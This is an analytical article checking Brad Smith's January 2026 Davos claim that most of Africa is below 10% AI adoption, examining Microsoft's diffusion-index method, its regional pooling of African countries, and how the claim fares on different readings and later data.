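# Brad Smith's claim at Davos in 2026 that most of Africa is below 10% AI adoption

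## What Brad Smith said at Davos

Brad Smith, the president and vice chair of Microsoft, spoke about AI adoption at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, in January 2026. He said "Most of Africa's below 10%," meaning that in most of Africa fewer than one person in ten uses AI. The meeting brings together political and business leaders each winter, and much of the discussion in 2026 was about which countries build AI, who pays for the data centres that run it, and who uses it.

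Smith was talking about generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek that produces text, images or code on request. AI adoption is the share of a population that uses such software. Microsoft often calls this "diffusion", which Smith described at Davos as "a fancy word for adoption or usage", according to GZERO Media's summary of the discussion, *AI and the new world order* (2026). Throughout his remarks, Smith also refers to the Global North and Global South, the two groups into which Microsoft sorts the world's economies, roughly the richer and the poorer ones. He also refers to a digital divide, which is a difference between groups or countries in access to digital technology and in the use of it. People need an internet connection to use a chatbot, but many who have one don't use chatbots.

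### The panel

Smith made the remark about Africa during a discussion that GZERO streamed on 21 January 2026. Five days earlier, GZERO Media (2026) said the discussion would move from raising money for AI to "execution", meaning how countries turn investment into access for ordinary people. Richard Quest of CNN moderated. The other panelists were Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister; Arancha González Laya, a former Spanish foreign minister who is now dean of the Paris School of International Affairs; Strive Masiyiwa, the founder and executive chairman of the African technology company Cassava Technologies; and Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded GZERO and its parent company, the consultancy Eurasia Group.

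The discussion was part of Global Stage, a series GZERO presents "in partnership with Microsoft", which it discloses beneath the video. Smith was therefore citing Microsoft's own estimate of the use of a kind of product it sells, at an event it helped to put on. Microsoft's involvement has no bearing on whether the estimate is right, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

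### His words and GZERO's

On 22 January GZERO published a short clip from the discussion with a few lines of text, and most later readers probably saw the claim there. According to GZERO Media (2026), Smith described a "diffusion index" that measures "the percentage of the population in each country that is using generative AI". He then said that most of Africa was below 10%.

The rest of that text is GZERO's own. GZERO wrote that the United Arab Emirates and Singapore "top global rankings" while many parts of Africa "lag far behind". It also wrote the end of the sentence that quotes Smith, about a growing digital divide "that could shape economic and geopolitical outcomes". Because that phrase directly follows his words, a hurried reader could easily attribute it to him. He may well agree with it, but attributing a prediction about geopolitics to him would require a better source than this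 clip.

At Davos, Smith recorded an episode of his podcast, Tools and Weapons, with Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. In the transcript of *His Excellency Khaldoon Al Mubarak* (2026), Smith says that the Emirates ended 2025 with 64% of the population using AI and that Singapore came second "with 60". After that, he says, "you start to fall dramatically when you look at other countries."

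GZERO Media's write-up of the full panel also quoted Smith's comparison between North and South only in fragments, as "The global north… 25%… The global south… 14%". He had given the same figures in full the day before, in one of the Forum's own sessions. The digital-policy observatory Digital Watch published a transcript of that session, *AI Power Play, No Referees* (2026). In it, Smith attributes the numbers to "the diffusion report that we released a couple of weeks ago" and says that the report "estimated" them. He adds that "the gap is getting wider."

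Smith presented the figures as an estimate from a named report. *Live from Davos 2026*, the Forum's live blog (Markovitz, Letzing and colleagues, 2026), kept the attribution with the phrase "according to Microsoft data". GZERO's write-up of the panel omits the source and states the 10% figure for Africa as a fact rather than an estimate.

### The report behind the numbers

Smith was drawing on a report that Microsoft published on 8 January 2026, covering the second half of 2025. *Global AI adoption in 2025*, Microsoft's summary of the report, puts adoption at 24.7% in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. It lists the United Arab Emirates at 64.0% and Singapore at 60.9%. Smith's spoken numbers match these figures, allowing for some rounding. Worldwide, roughly one person in six had used a generative AI tool, a share 1.2 percentage points higher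 than in the first half of the year.

Microsoft defines diffusion as the share of people who used a generative AI product during a given period. It calculates this share from telemetry, the usage data that computers send back to the software maker, and adjusts for factors such as internet access and the devices people own. The company concedes that "no single metric is perfect, and this one is no exception." Its definition counts someone who tried a chatbot once in six months the same as someone who works with one all day, so the index measures how far AI has spread but is a poor guide to how much people rely on it.

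Smith spoke of "the population", but the report's percentages cover only people of working age, from 15 to 64. This leaves out many people in Africa, which, as he noted on his podcast, has the world's youngest population. The difference doesn't weaken his claim, because if fewer than 10% of working-age people in a country use AI, the share of the whole population is also below 10%, unless children and older people use it more than working-age people do.

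Microsoft's summary contains no figure for Africa. It mentions the continent only in connection with DeepSeek, the free Chinese chatbot, which Microsoft says has gained ground there with the help of promotion and partnerships with firms such as Huawei. "Most of Africa's below 10%" is Smith's own reading of the report's country-by-country estimates, so it has to be checked against them.

### The comparison with colonial railways

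Smith also compared AI with the infrastructure of the colonial era, as accounts of that week report. He did so at the Forum session of 20 January, not on the GZERO panel. Bremmer moderated the session, and Smith appeared alongside Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, and two ministers, Khalid Al-Falih of Saudi Arabia and Ashwini Vaishnaw of India.

Both ministers had been insisting that their countries belong in the first rank of AI powers. Smith proposed setting Saudi Arabia and India aside and comparing the North and the South as wholes, with AI adoption at 25% in the North and 14% in the South. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he traced much of the world's economic divide to colonial powers, saying that they built railways in India and across Africa to move troops, control territory and extract minerals, "but they never built power plants for the population."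 He said AI would close this divide rather than worsen it only if "we embark on building infrastructure across the global south" and adopt strategies to stimulate demand. He thought India and Saudi Arabia were on the right track, but said it was hard to "be equally optimistic" about Africa.

The transcript contains some errors (it once gives Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 programme as "Option 2030"), so it may have a few other words wrong. The substance looks reliable, since Markovitz and colleagues report the sentence about building infrastructure in almost the same words, although they leave out the colonial history that led up to it.

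This is very compressed as economic history, and Smith offered no evidence for it on stage. It is more interesting as an argument about AI, because the railways in his story were real, expensive infrastructure. The problem, as he tells it, was that they served someone other than the people who lived beside them. The same could happen with data centres. One built in Africa mainly for customers abroad would be more like the railway than the power plant.

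Ishan Pratap Singh, a young entrepreneur from New Delhi, asked Smith what the equivalents of railways and power plants are for AI. Smith did not really answer the question. He said AI is the seventh technology to need large-scale infrastructure, after canals, railways, electricity, the telephone, highways and airports. He added that private companies are paying for much of it around the world, which he called good news. He then went through the shortages, beginning with people. He said Europe has 14 data scientists for every one in Africa.

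Earlier in the session, Smith talked about American towns that object to data centres. He said people there want to know whether their electricity bills will rise and whether the jobs will go to their neighbours or to newcomers. He called those questions legitimate and expected people in other parts of the world to ask them too. He put it this way: "If people benefit, will it be us?"

### The argument as a whole

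Smith never set out his case step by step, but his remarks on the panel, at the Forum session and elsewhere in public during those months add up to an argument with seven premises. Some premises are much better documented as his than others.

1. AI use can be measured country by country. The diffusion index exists to do this, and the two premises that follow depend on its being at least roughly right.

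2. Most of Africa is below 10%. The index yields one number per country, so the natural reading is "most African countries". The words could also mean "most Africans", which is a different claim, since a few large countries hold much of the continent's population.

3. The gap between North and South is growing. Smith said so at the Forum session, and Microsoft reports that adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South during the second half of 2025.

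4. Africans use AI less because they lack power, connectivity and skills. At an earlier Global Stage panel, reported by GZERO Media (2025), Smith said that AI needs a foundation of "electricity, internet, and digital skills". On his Davos podcast he said that about 40% of Africa's population is still waiting for electricity. González Laya gave the panel figures for the whole world: 700 million people without electricity, three billion without internet access and 1.5 billion adults without digital skills. It is one thing to say that nobody can use AI without these basics and another to say that their absence explains the gap. Microsoft's *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, a post from February 2026, keeps to the more cautious version and describes infrastructure as a "prerequisite". Microsoft's own ranking is a reason for caution too. The United States leads the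 world in AI infrastructure and yet comes 24th in use, at 28.3%.

5. Investment follows demand, and governments can create demand. They can do so by using AI themselves, Smith argued in a second clip from the panel, GZERO Media's *Africa's AI future* (2026), and by joining forces, so that a data centre in Kenya, for example, serves several East African countries. At the Forum session he added training to the list. Teaching skills costs a government far less than building data centres, he said, and it gives private companies a reason to build them.

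6. If this does not happen, Chinese capital will fill the space. "At the end of the day, the capital therefore, will flow from China," he said on the panel. He had also raised the matter with the Financial Times. As heise online's *Microsoft warns of China's dominance in emerging markets* recounts, he told the newspaper that Chinese subsidies were undercutting American providers, and he called for international development banks to invest. Microsoft is one of those American providers.

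7. Countries where few people use AI will pay a price for it. Here Smith's own words from Davos are thinnest, since the phrase about economic and geopolitical outcomes is GZERO's. The nearest he came was at the Forum session, where he asked whether AI would "exacerbate this divide" and offered the power plants that colonial governments never built as his reason to worry.

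## How Microsoft estimates the share of people using AI

Smith's argument begins with a measure called AI User Share, which he called the diffusion index. Five researchers at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab designed it and set out their method in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, November 2025).

The team was trying to fill a real hole. Comparable surveys of AI use were scarce outside the United States, industry studies counted companies rather than people, and a World Bank study had estimated use only among people already online. Microsoft, by contrast, can see what happens on Windows computers in most of the world. The trouble is that many people, especially in poorer countries, go online with a phone and rarely touch a computer. The researchers therefore measure AI use on Windows and scale the result up to everyone else. In outline, their formula is:

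AI User Share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

The share of Microsoft users who use AI is the only term based on observed AI use. The device and mobile terms convert this figure for Windows users into one for a population.

### What Windows computers record

The telemetry comes from Windows computers whose owners haven't opted out of sharing it. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that it covers more than a billion devices. The size of the sample doesn't make Windows users representative of people who don't use Windows.

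The researchers search these data for visits to 19 AI services. These include ChatGPT, Claude, Google Gemini, Grok and Microsoft's own Copilot, as well as Chinese services such as DeepSeek and ERNIE Bot and Russian ones such as Alice and GigaChat. The list also includes a few specialised products, such as the image generator Midjourney and the tutoring tool Khanmigo. Misra and colleagues don't state a minimum number of visits.

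They then drop everyone with less than 90 minutes of usage in a month, or about three minutes a day. This must refer to use of the computer or of the Microsoft software on it, because the researchers want to remove people who barely use the product, perhaps because they do most things on another device, and who could "skew our AI usage numbers downward". A minimum for time spent with chatbots would itself push the numbers down. Dropping people who barely use the product raises the estimate, probably most where many people switch on a computer only now and then, because those who remain in the data are the keener computer users. AIport's *AI Diffusion or AI Visibility*, a critical review of Microsoft's figures, instead takes the rule to mean 90 minutes on AI services and objects that it excludes casual users.

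In some countries, very few users agree to share their data. The researchers don't trust the national figure on its own there, so they blend it with the global average. Let *a* be the share of a country's users who send data and *A* the global average of that share. Let *n* be the percentage of the country's observed users who use AI and *g* the global average of that percentage. If *a* is above *A*, the team keeps *n* as it stands. Otherwise it uses:

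blended figure = *g* × (*A* − *a*)/*A* + *n* × *a*/*A*

If users in a country share data at half the average rate, Microsoft's estimate for that country is the average of the share of users observed using AI there and the worldwide share. In an invented example where 10% of observed users in the country use AI, against 20% worldwide, the estimate is 15%, which is 50% higher than the observed share.

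AIport complains that blending "flattens regional differences and undercounts actual adoption". Blending does flatten differences, but it undercounts adoption only where AI use is above the global average, and it raises the estimate in countries with low use. Misra and colleagues mention parts of Europe as the main places with this problem. They don't publish the rates at which users share data, so outsiders can't tell which African figures, if any, the blending has raised. A country with too little traffic for its own estimate, or with fewer than two million people, gets a pooled regional estimate, a single figure computed from several countries' combined data.

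### How many people have a computer

The researchers next estimate access to computers. They divide the number of Windows devices active in a month by Windows' share of the PC and tablet market, which they take from the web analytics company StatCounter, to estimate the total number of PCs and tablets in the country. They then divide that total by the working-age population to get the number of devices per person, which can be more than one in a rich country.

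They don't multiply by this ratio directly. They rescale it first:

device factor = 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) / (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio) + 0.1

The country with the fewest devices per person gets a factor of 0.1. Countries at or above the 90th percentile get 1, which keeps those with the most devices from distorting the scale. The factor therefore measures where a country falls between these two points, although it appears in the outline formula as the percentage of the population with a desktop device.

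In countries with few devices, the factor can be much larger than the ratio. Suppose that the lowest ratio is 0.01 devices per person and the 90th-percentile ratio is 0.91 (both numbers are invented). A country with ten devices for every hundred people of working age then gets a factor of 0.19, nearly twice its ratio of 0.10. The country with the lowest ratio gets a factor of 0.1, ten times its ratio.

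Misra and colleagues added the 0.1 because without it "low-access countries could yield unrealistically low AI usage estimates". This reasoning has some merit, since one computer in a school or an internet café may serve dozens of people, and a count of devices misses that. But they chose the 0.1 rather than measuring it, and it affects the estimates most in the countries Smith was talking about.

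### Adding phones

To include phones, the researchers multiply the estimated share of people who use AI on a desktop by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, which also comes from StatCounter. The result is an estimate of the share who use AI on a phone. Adding the two shares would count people who use both devices twice, so the team subtracts an estimate of the overlap. If *D* is the desktop share and *M* the phone share, then:

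AI User Share = *D* + *M* − *D* × *M*

Here is the whole calculation for an imaginary country, worked out for two different traffic ratios. All the inputs are invented.

| Step | Mobile ratio of 1.5 | Mobile ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Windows users who use AI | 20% | 20% |
| Device factor | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Desktop share (20% × 0.19) | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Phone share (desktop share × ratio) | 5.7% | 11.4% |
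| Estimated overlap | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| AI User Share | 9.3% | 14.8% |

Microsoft would have observed the same AI use in both cases. The country's AI User Share is below 10% or well above it depending on how much of its general web traffic comes from phones, and it reaches 10% at a mobile ratio of about 1.7. The 0.1 in the device factor has a similar effect. If the scale started at 0 instead of 0.1, the imaginary country's factor would be 0.10 instead of 0.19, and its AI User Share at a mobile ratio of 1.5 would be 4.9% instead of 9.3%.

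The phone step matters most where people go online mainly by phone. Before the overlap is subtracted, phones account for about a third of the estimate where mobile traffic is half of desktop traffic, and three quarters where it is three times desktop traffic. So the less people use computers, the more of the estimate comes from the multiplier rather than from observation.

The researchers distrusted very high traffic ratios, so if a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, they replace it with that average. They picked 1.8 from the global distribution, where it marks roughly the top tenth of countries. The rule protects against bad data, but it can give a country a much lower estimate than one with slightly less phone use. If the regional average is 2, for example, the limit is 3.6. With the desktop share from the table, a country with a ratio of 3.5 keeps it and gets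 an estimate of 16.6%, while a country with a ratio of 3.7 is assigned the average of 2 and gets 11.1%. The rule could therefore substantially lower the estimate for a country where nearly everyone goes online by phone, and the published table doesn't show where the team applied it.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Misra and colleagues assume that people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same proportion as the rest of their time on the web. They admit that their assumptions about phones are "difficult to validate", and this one could be wrong in either direction. If people read news and social media on their phones but turn to a computer when they want a chatbot's help with an essay or a spreadsheet, the traffic ratio overstates AI use on phones. If they use ChatGPT mostly through its phone app, which web traffic may largely miss, the ratio understates it.

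The calculation also combines StatCounter's ratio, which compares amounts of traffic, with the desktop share, which is a share of people. One person who opens 200 pages a day on a phone adds as much to mobile traffic as ten people who open 20 each. Even if AI use followed web traffic perfectly, the ratio would give the right number of phone users only if phone and desktop users generated about the same amount of traffic on average.

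There is some evidence that people use AI differently on phones and desktops. An article from DeepLearning.AI, *Microsoft study shows people use AI very differently at different times*, describes research in which users were much more likely to discuss health and fitness on phones than on desktops. This is a reason to doubt that behaviour on the two devices is interchangeable. But it doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low, because it concerns what people ask a chatbot, not how many people use one.

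The assumption that Windows users resemble everyone else looks weaker, at least in poor countries. Where computers are rare, the people who have them are probably richer and better educated than those who only have a phone, and more likely to be students or office workers. These differences should make them more likely to use AI. The phone share is nevertheless calculated from their rate of use. If AI were half as common among phone users in the imaginary country as the multiplication implies, the result at a ratio of 1.5 would be 6.5%, not 9.3%. Misra and colleagues warn, when discussing policy, that people who get internet access in future may have weaker digital skills than early adopters. The same could well be true of people who are already online but only by phone.

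They also assume that using AI on a desktop makes a person neither more nor less likely to use it on a phone. This is surely false, since someone who likes ChatGPT on a laptop will often want it on a phone too. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and expect it to cause "a slight overestimation", but the error could be larger. In the example, their assumption puts the overlap at 0.2 percentage points. If everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the overlap would be 3.8 points and the AI User Share would fall to 5.7%. That is the extreme case, but most people in Africa who own a computer presumably also own a phone, so the true overlap may be closer to it than the researchers suppose.

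If the estimates for Africa are too high for these reasons, Smith's claim is more likely to be true. But the estimates could also be too low, because Microsoft can't see all AI use.

### AI inside WhatsApp and other apps

The list of 19 services includes Meta.ai but not WhatsApp, where people can use Meta's assistant, Meta AI, without opening a chatbot's website. Adding WhatsApp would help only a little, because the data come from Windows computers. They don't directly record what people do on their phones, whether they use an assistant inside a messaging app or ChatGPT's own app.

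Microsoft accounts for phones only through the web traffic ratio, so its AI data doesn't include a question that a trader asks Meta AI in WhatsApp on her phone. The multiplier adjusts for phone users in general, but the size of that adjustment depends on what Windows users do and on overall web traffic. The estimate might therefore barely change even if every WhatsApp user in her country started using Meta AI.

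AIport raises the same objection with examples from China and Russia, such as the Yuanbao assistant inside the messaging app WeChat and the AI features of Yandex's browser. It adds that the list omits Doubao, a Chinese chatbot from ByteDance with a reported 100 million daily users. According to AIport, official Chinese statistics put generative AI use at about 36.5% of the population in 2025, while Microsoft's figure was 16.3%. China is an unusual case, with many domestic apps and, as Misra and colleagues acknowledge, patchy Windows data. The gap may be a different size in Kenya or Senegal, but the Chinese figures show how much the method can undercount when people use AI through services Microsoft doesn't measure.

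This is partly a question of definition. Google Gemini is on the list and Google's search page is not, so someone who reads an AI-written answer above the search results apparently doesn't count as a user. That seems reasonable if the aim is to count people who seek out AI. But someone who asks an assistant in WhatsApp for help is also seeking out AI, and it is hard to think of a definition that would count ChatGPT users but not her.

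### Comparisons with other data

The researchers compared their results with Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is in different places. Search interest in "ChatGPT" was exceptionally high in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama. They say this supports their finding that Windows users in many developing countries are enthusiastic about AI, and makes the metric more credible.

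The comparison is rather thin support. None of the five countries is in Africa, and the researchers report no correlation across countries as a whole. Sri Lanka doesn't fit their own table, where its AI User Share is 6.2%, among the lowest in the world, and still looks low among people with internet access. Searches are also an imperfect sign of use, because a regular user can go straight to ChatGPT without searching for it. The link in the paper's reference list leads to results for "chatgp" over a single day, which may be a copying error but makes the comparison hard to repeat.

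Misra and colleagues also compared their ranking with several indices of countries' AI development. Their top five countries all appear in the top 20 of those indices. This gives some support to the rankings of Singapore and France, but it doesn't help check the figures for Africa, because the researchers note that many such indices leave out poor countries.

Microsoft has a better case against the World Bank study, which ranked countries by ChatGPT traffic per internet user. That ranking put Brunei, Suriname and St. Kitts and Nevis at the top, probably because a few heavy users can distort the traffic of a tiny country. Counting people avoids this problem, but it can return in the phone step, which uses web traffic.

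Microsoft's researchers report a strong relationship between AI User Share and national wealth, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). This is limited evidence that the estimates are sensible, because the researchers multiply by a factor that rises with the number of computers per person, and people in richer countries own more computers. They would find much of this correlation even if Windows users in every country were equally likely to use AI.

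The best evidence for the measure is probably that it responds quickly to events. After the launch of DeepSeek's model in January 2025, the three-month average for China rose from 8% to 20%. An annual survey would have shown this much later. The main country table, however, lists China at only 15.4%, probably because the researchers pool data going back to late 2024 for most comparisons between countries. Pooling makes the figures steadier but slower to reflect rapid growth.

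### Stated limits and later versions

Misra and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their metric, which is "inherently biased toward desktop platforms and the Microsoft user demographic". They also accept that people may behave differently on other companies' products, and warn that data are limited in Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. As a remedy, they suggest adding data from phone app trackers such as Sensor Tower, or from web traffic services such as Semrush and SimilarWeb.

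The paper and Microsoft's reports differ, without a published explanation, on whether the estimates are adjusted for internet penetration. In the January 2026 report that Smith cited, Microsoft says it adjusts the data for "internet penetration", among other things, but the formula in the paper contains no such term. The researchers use figures on internet access from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, only after calculating AI User Share, to work out what it would be among the connected population. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), published in May, repeats the wording about internet penetration and refers readers to the same paper for details. Our World in Data (2026), which republishes the estimates, also repeats the wording.

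Loose wording is the most likely explanation. The number of active devices and the amount of mobile traffic both depend on how many people are online, so using them could count as an indirect adjustment for internet access. Microsoft could also have added a step after the paper came out, but the January report's figures for the first half of 2025 match the paper's wherever the two overlap in the top 30, including 59.4% for the United Arab Emirates and 25.9% for South Korea. If Microsoft did add a step, it didn't apply it to that earlier period, and comparing the two halves of the year would make little sense.

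Microsoft's later published work extends the measure but does not revise it for the world as a whole. In *AI Diffusion US Technical Report*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate AI use in each American county. To deal with small samples, errors in locating users from their internet addresses and differences in local digital infrastructure, they use a statistical model that draws on neighbouring counties, state effects and demographic data. Small samples and uneven infrastructure are at least as much of a problem in much of Africa, where the 2025 method relies on simpler averages.

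Microsoft released another global report in September 2026, again covering 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). In its May report, Microsoft still described its own telemetry as the source of the estimates and did not mention adding the phone-app data the researchers had proposed.

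## Is most of Africa below 10%?

Most African economies were below 10% in the data Smith had in January 2026. Microsoft's table for the second half of 2025 lists 46 African economies, and 33 of them are below 10%. The other 13 range from 10.9% in Morocco and Gambia to 21.1% in South Africa. The split was also 33 to 13 in the first half of the year.

The table leaves out eight African countries, all with fewer than two million people, such as Mauritius, Djibouti and Cape Verde. Even if all eight were above 10%, 33 of the continent's 54 countries would still be below it.

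Smith may have chosen 10% because it is the upper limit of the lowest band on the world map in Microsoft's January report. Nothing in particular changes when a country crosses 10%, and many African countries are close to it, as the table shows.

| African economies | AI User Share, second half of 2025 | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 21.1% | Own |
| Namibia, Botswana, Libya, Egypt, Gabon | 13.4% to 13.8% | Own |
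| Senegal, Tunisia, Zambia, Algeria | 12.0% to 12.9% | Own |
| Côte d'Ivoire, Morocco, Gambia | 10.9% to 11.7% | Own |
| Angola, Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique | 9.7% | Pooled |
| Twelve in West Africa, including Nigeria and Ghana | 9.3% | Pooled |
| Lesotho | 9.1% | Own |
| Kenya | 8.1% | Own |
| Five in Central Africa, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo | 7.8% | Pooled |
| Zimbabwe | 7.6% | Own |
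| Eight in East Africa, including Ethiopia and Tanzania | 6.8% | Pooled |
| Rwanda | 6.3% | Own |

South Africa is more than seven percentage points ahead of the next country, Namibia. Every other African economy in the table is below the 14.1% average for the Global South, so Smith's general point about low adoption in Africa doesn't depend on the 10% cutoff.

Another 22 economies outside Africa are also below 10%, including Cambodia, which has the lowest figure in the world at 5.1%. Russia, at 8.0%, is almost level with Kenya. Misra and colleagues warn that their Russian data are incomplete, so a figure this low can result from gaps in Microsoft's data as well as from people not using AI.

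### Four numbers for 29 countries

Nigeria, Niger and ten other West African countries have exactly the same AI User Share because Microsoft uses a pooled regional estimate for all twelve. It does this for countries that are too small or when it receives too little data from them.

Misra and colleagues grouped countries that had too little data with their neighbours where they could. Their example is East Africa, which combines Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda. The East Africa figure excludes Kenya and Rwanda, which have their own estimates.

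In the appendix to their paper, the researchers mark such countries with a dagger and the note "Region-imputed estimate due to insufficient telemetry coverage". The daggers apply to the figures for the first half of 2025, but the African countries marked are exactly the 29 that share figures in the January table, so Microsoft evidently kept the same groups for the second half.

Of the 33 countries below 10%, 29 have a shared figure. The other four, Lesotho, Kenya, Zimbabwe and Rwanda, have their own estimates. Of the 17 African countries with their own estimates, 13 are above 10%.

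Of the 36 economies that Misra and colleagues marked as pooled, 29 are in Africa. The other seven are Afghanistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Venezuela, Guyana, Suriname and French Guiana. The measure is therefore least detailed for the continent Smith's claim is about.

*Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) warns that countries without enough data receive their region's average, and that this affects many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, "where several appear with identical values". Microsoft's reports of January and May 2026 print the shared values without the daggers, in the same columns and to the same decimal place as the figures for France or Japan. A reader could easily think that Microsoft had measured adoption in Nigeria.

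The paper's appendix also shows that a shared figure can fit a particular country badly. Misra and colleagues put AI use among the connected population at 22% in Kenya, 25% in South Africa, 55% in Burundi and 66% in Uganda. Their figure for Uganda is the highest in the world, ahead of Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

Dividing East Africa's pooled AI adoption estimate of 6.4% by Uganda's internet access rate of just under 10% implies that Ugandans who are online use AI more than Singaporeans do, which is very hard to believe. Either the pooled estimate is too high for Uganda or the internet access figure is too low, or perhaps both.

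The researchers were more careful with the pooled figures than most people who quote them. They analyzed individual countries only among the 111 economies with enough data, which excludes Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

### How much pooling weakens the claim

The 17 countries with their own estimates tend to be richer than the pooled ones, so the 13 of 17 doesn't show that most of Africa is above 10%. In Misra and colleagues' table, nine of the 17, including all of North Africa, have a national income of more than $3,000 per person, while none of the pooled countries with a listed income reaches $2,500. AI User Share rises strongly with income, so it is probably lower on average in the pooled countries than in the 17, as in Microsoft's figures.

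Thin data may itself be a sign of low use. If Microsoft receives little traffic from Chad or South Sudan, a likely reason is that few people there have computers on which to use AI. This reasoning doesn't cover phones, but it makes it unlikely that Microsoft is missing a large number of AI users in either country by relying on an average.

The amount of traffic alone doesn't explain why Nigeria has no estimate of its own. Nigeria has well over 200 million people and must have many times more Windows computers than Gambia, which has an estimate despite having fewer than three million people. Gabon, Botswana and Lesotho, which are about as small as Gambia, also have estimates.

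Perhaps the researchers looked at the share of a country's computers that send data, which would fit the word "coverage" in their note, but they don't publish the threshold. Whatever the reason, the lack of an estimate for Nigeria is poor evidence that few Nigerians use AI.

An average can also hide large differences within a group. Ghana's income per person is about three and a half times Niger's, yet both are at 9.3%. Nigeria has a little under 60% of the people in the West African group. If the group's figure is right and countries are weighted by population, the other eleven countries would have to average about 7% if Nigeria's true figure were 11%, or about 11% if it were 8%.

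In the first case, only Nigeria would move above 10%, so the count would barely change. In the second, all eleven of the others could be above 10%, which would leave 22 of the 46 African economies below it and make Smith's claim false. The second case looks less likely, because nine of the eleven are poorer than Nigeria. But income isn't a perfect guide, since Gambia is also poorer than Nigeria and is at 10.9%. Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, the other two West African countries with their own estimates, are also above 10%.

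Pooling is therefore a serious problem for estimates of individual countries such as Nigeria or Ghana, but a smaller one for a claim about the continent. If some countries in a group are above its average, others must be below it, so the errors partly cancel when counting how many countries are below 10%.

An error that shifted all the estimates in the same direction wouldn't cancel out. Sixteen countries, the twelve in West Africa and the four in the south, are estimated at 9.3% or 9.7%. Even if Microsoft is right about all the other countries, Smith's claim is true only if at least seven of these sixteen are below 10%. If the estimates for these two groups were too low by 8% in relative terms, all sixteen would be above 10%, and only 17 African economies would remain below it.

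Microsoft's method isn't accurate to within 8%, because the step that scales desktop use up to include phones can change an estimate by far more than that, in either direction. The table supports Smith's claim, but by a margin too small for the method to measure. "Around or below 10%" would have been safer.

### Countries, people and the average

So far "most of Africa" has meant most African countries. This is the most natural meaning, but a listener could take it in two other ways.

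The claim could mean that most Africans live in countries where fewer than 10% of people use AI. On rounded population figures for 2024, about 1.14 billion of the 1.5 billion people in the 46 economies, or roughly three quarters, lived in such countries. This is slightly higher than the share of countries below 10% (33 of 46, or 72%) because four of the five most populous countries, Nigeria, Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Tanzania, are below 10%, and only Egypt is above it.

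Working-age populations would be better weights, since AI User Share covers people aged 15 to 64. They would lower the result, probably by two or three percentage points, because South Africa and North Africa, including Egypt, have relatively few children and would count for more. The result would still be a large majority.

This version of the claim relies even more heavily on pooling. All four of those large countries have shared figures, and about 70% of the people live in countries that do. The four countries that are below 10% on their own estimates have only about 90 million people, well over half of them in Kenya. The claim would still hold if Nigeria were really above 10%, because about 60% of Africans would live in countries below that level. If the whole West African group were above 10%, the share would be just under half.

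The third possibility is that Africa as a whole is below 10%, meaning that fewer than one in ten working-age Africans use AI. Smith didn't say this, but listeners could easily take him to mean it. It is a different claim, because a few countries with heavy use could raise the average above 10% even if most countries were below it.

Microsoft publishes no average AI adoption rate for Africa. Misra and colleagues compare world regions, but they count North Africa with the Middle East and say only that adoption in Sub-Saharan Africa was below 13% in June 2025. The continent's average must be calculated from the country table.

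The unweighted average of the 46 country figures for the second half of 2025 is 9.7%, and the population-weighted average is also about 9.7%. Weighting by working-age population instead would raise this slightly, to perhaps 9.8%. Without South Africa, the population-weighted average would be about 9.1%.

Smith's claim was therefore true at the end of 2025 on all three readings. On the readings that count countries and people, the majority was nearly three quarters. The average was only just below 10%, and would have been above it if Microsoft's estimates for Africa were too low by 4% in relative terms.

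### The first half of 2026

Smith's claim was out of date four months after Davos. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft raised its estimates for all 46 African economies. The West African group rose from 9.3% to 10.1% and the southern group from 9.7% to 10.9%, which moved 16 countries above 10%. That left 17 of the 46 below 10%: Lesotho (9.8%), Kenya (8.7%), the five countries in the Central African group (8.7%), Zimbabwe (8.5%), the eight in the East African group (7.6%) and Rwanda (7.2%).

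The other two readings changed with it. The population figures behind the table below are the same rounded ones as before.

| Meaning of "most of Africa is below 10%" | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| African economies below 10% | 33 of 46 | 17 of 46 |
| Share of Africans living in economies below 10% | About 75% | About 40% |
| Average for the 46 economies, weighted by population | About 9.7% | About 10.6% |

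The new figures cover January, when Smith made the claim. He couldn't have known them, and he was quoting the latest data Microsoft had published. Anyone who repeated the claim after May 2026 was using an old number.

Microsoft estimates that AI use in West Africa rose by only 0.8 percentage points, to 10.1%. This small rise had a large effect on the number of economies below 10% because Microsoft gives twelve countries the same figure, which had been just under 10%. If the new figure had been 9.9%, 29 of the 46 economies would still have been below 10%, and Smith's claim would still have been true.

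In both periods, the median African country belongs to this West African group, so whether most African countries are below 10% depends on a single estimate for Nigeria and eleven of its neighbours. Actual adoption in those twelve countries probably reached 10% at different times, and some may not have reached it yet.

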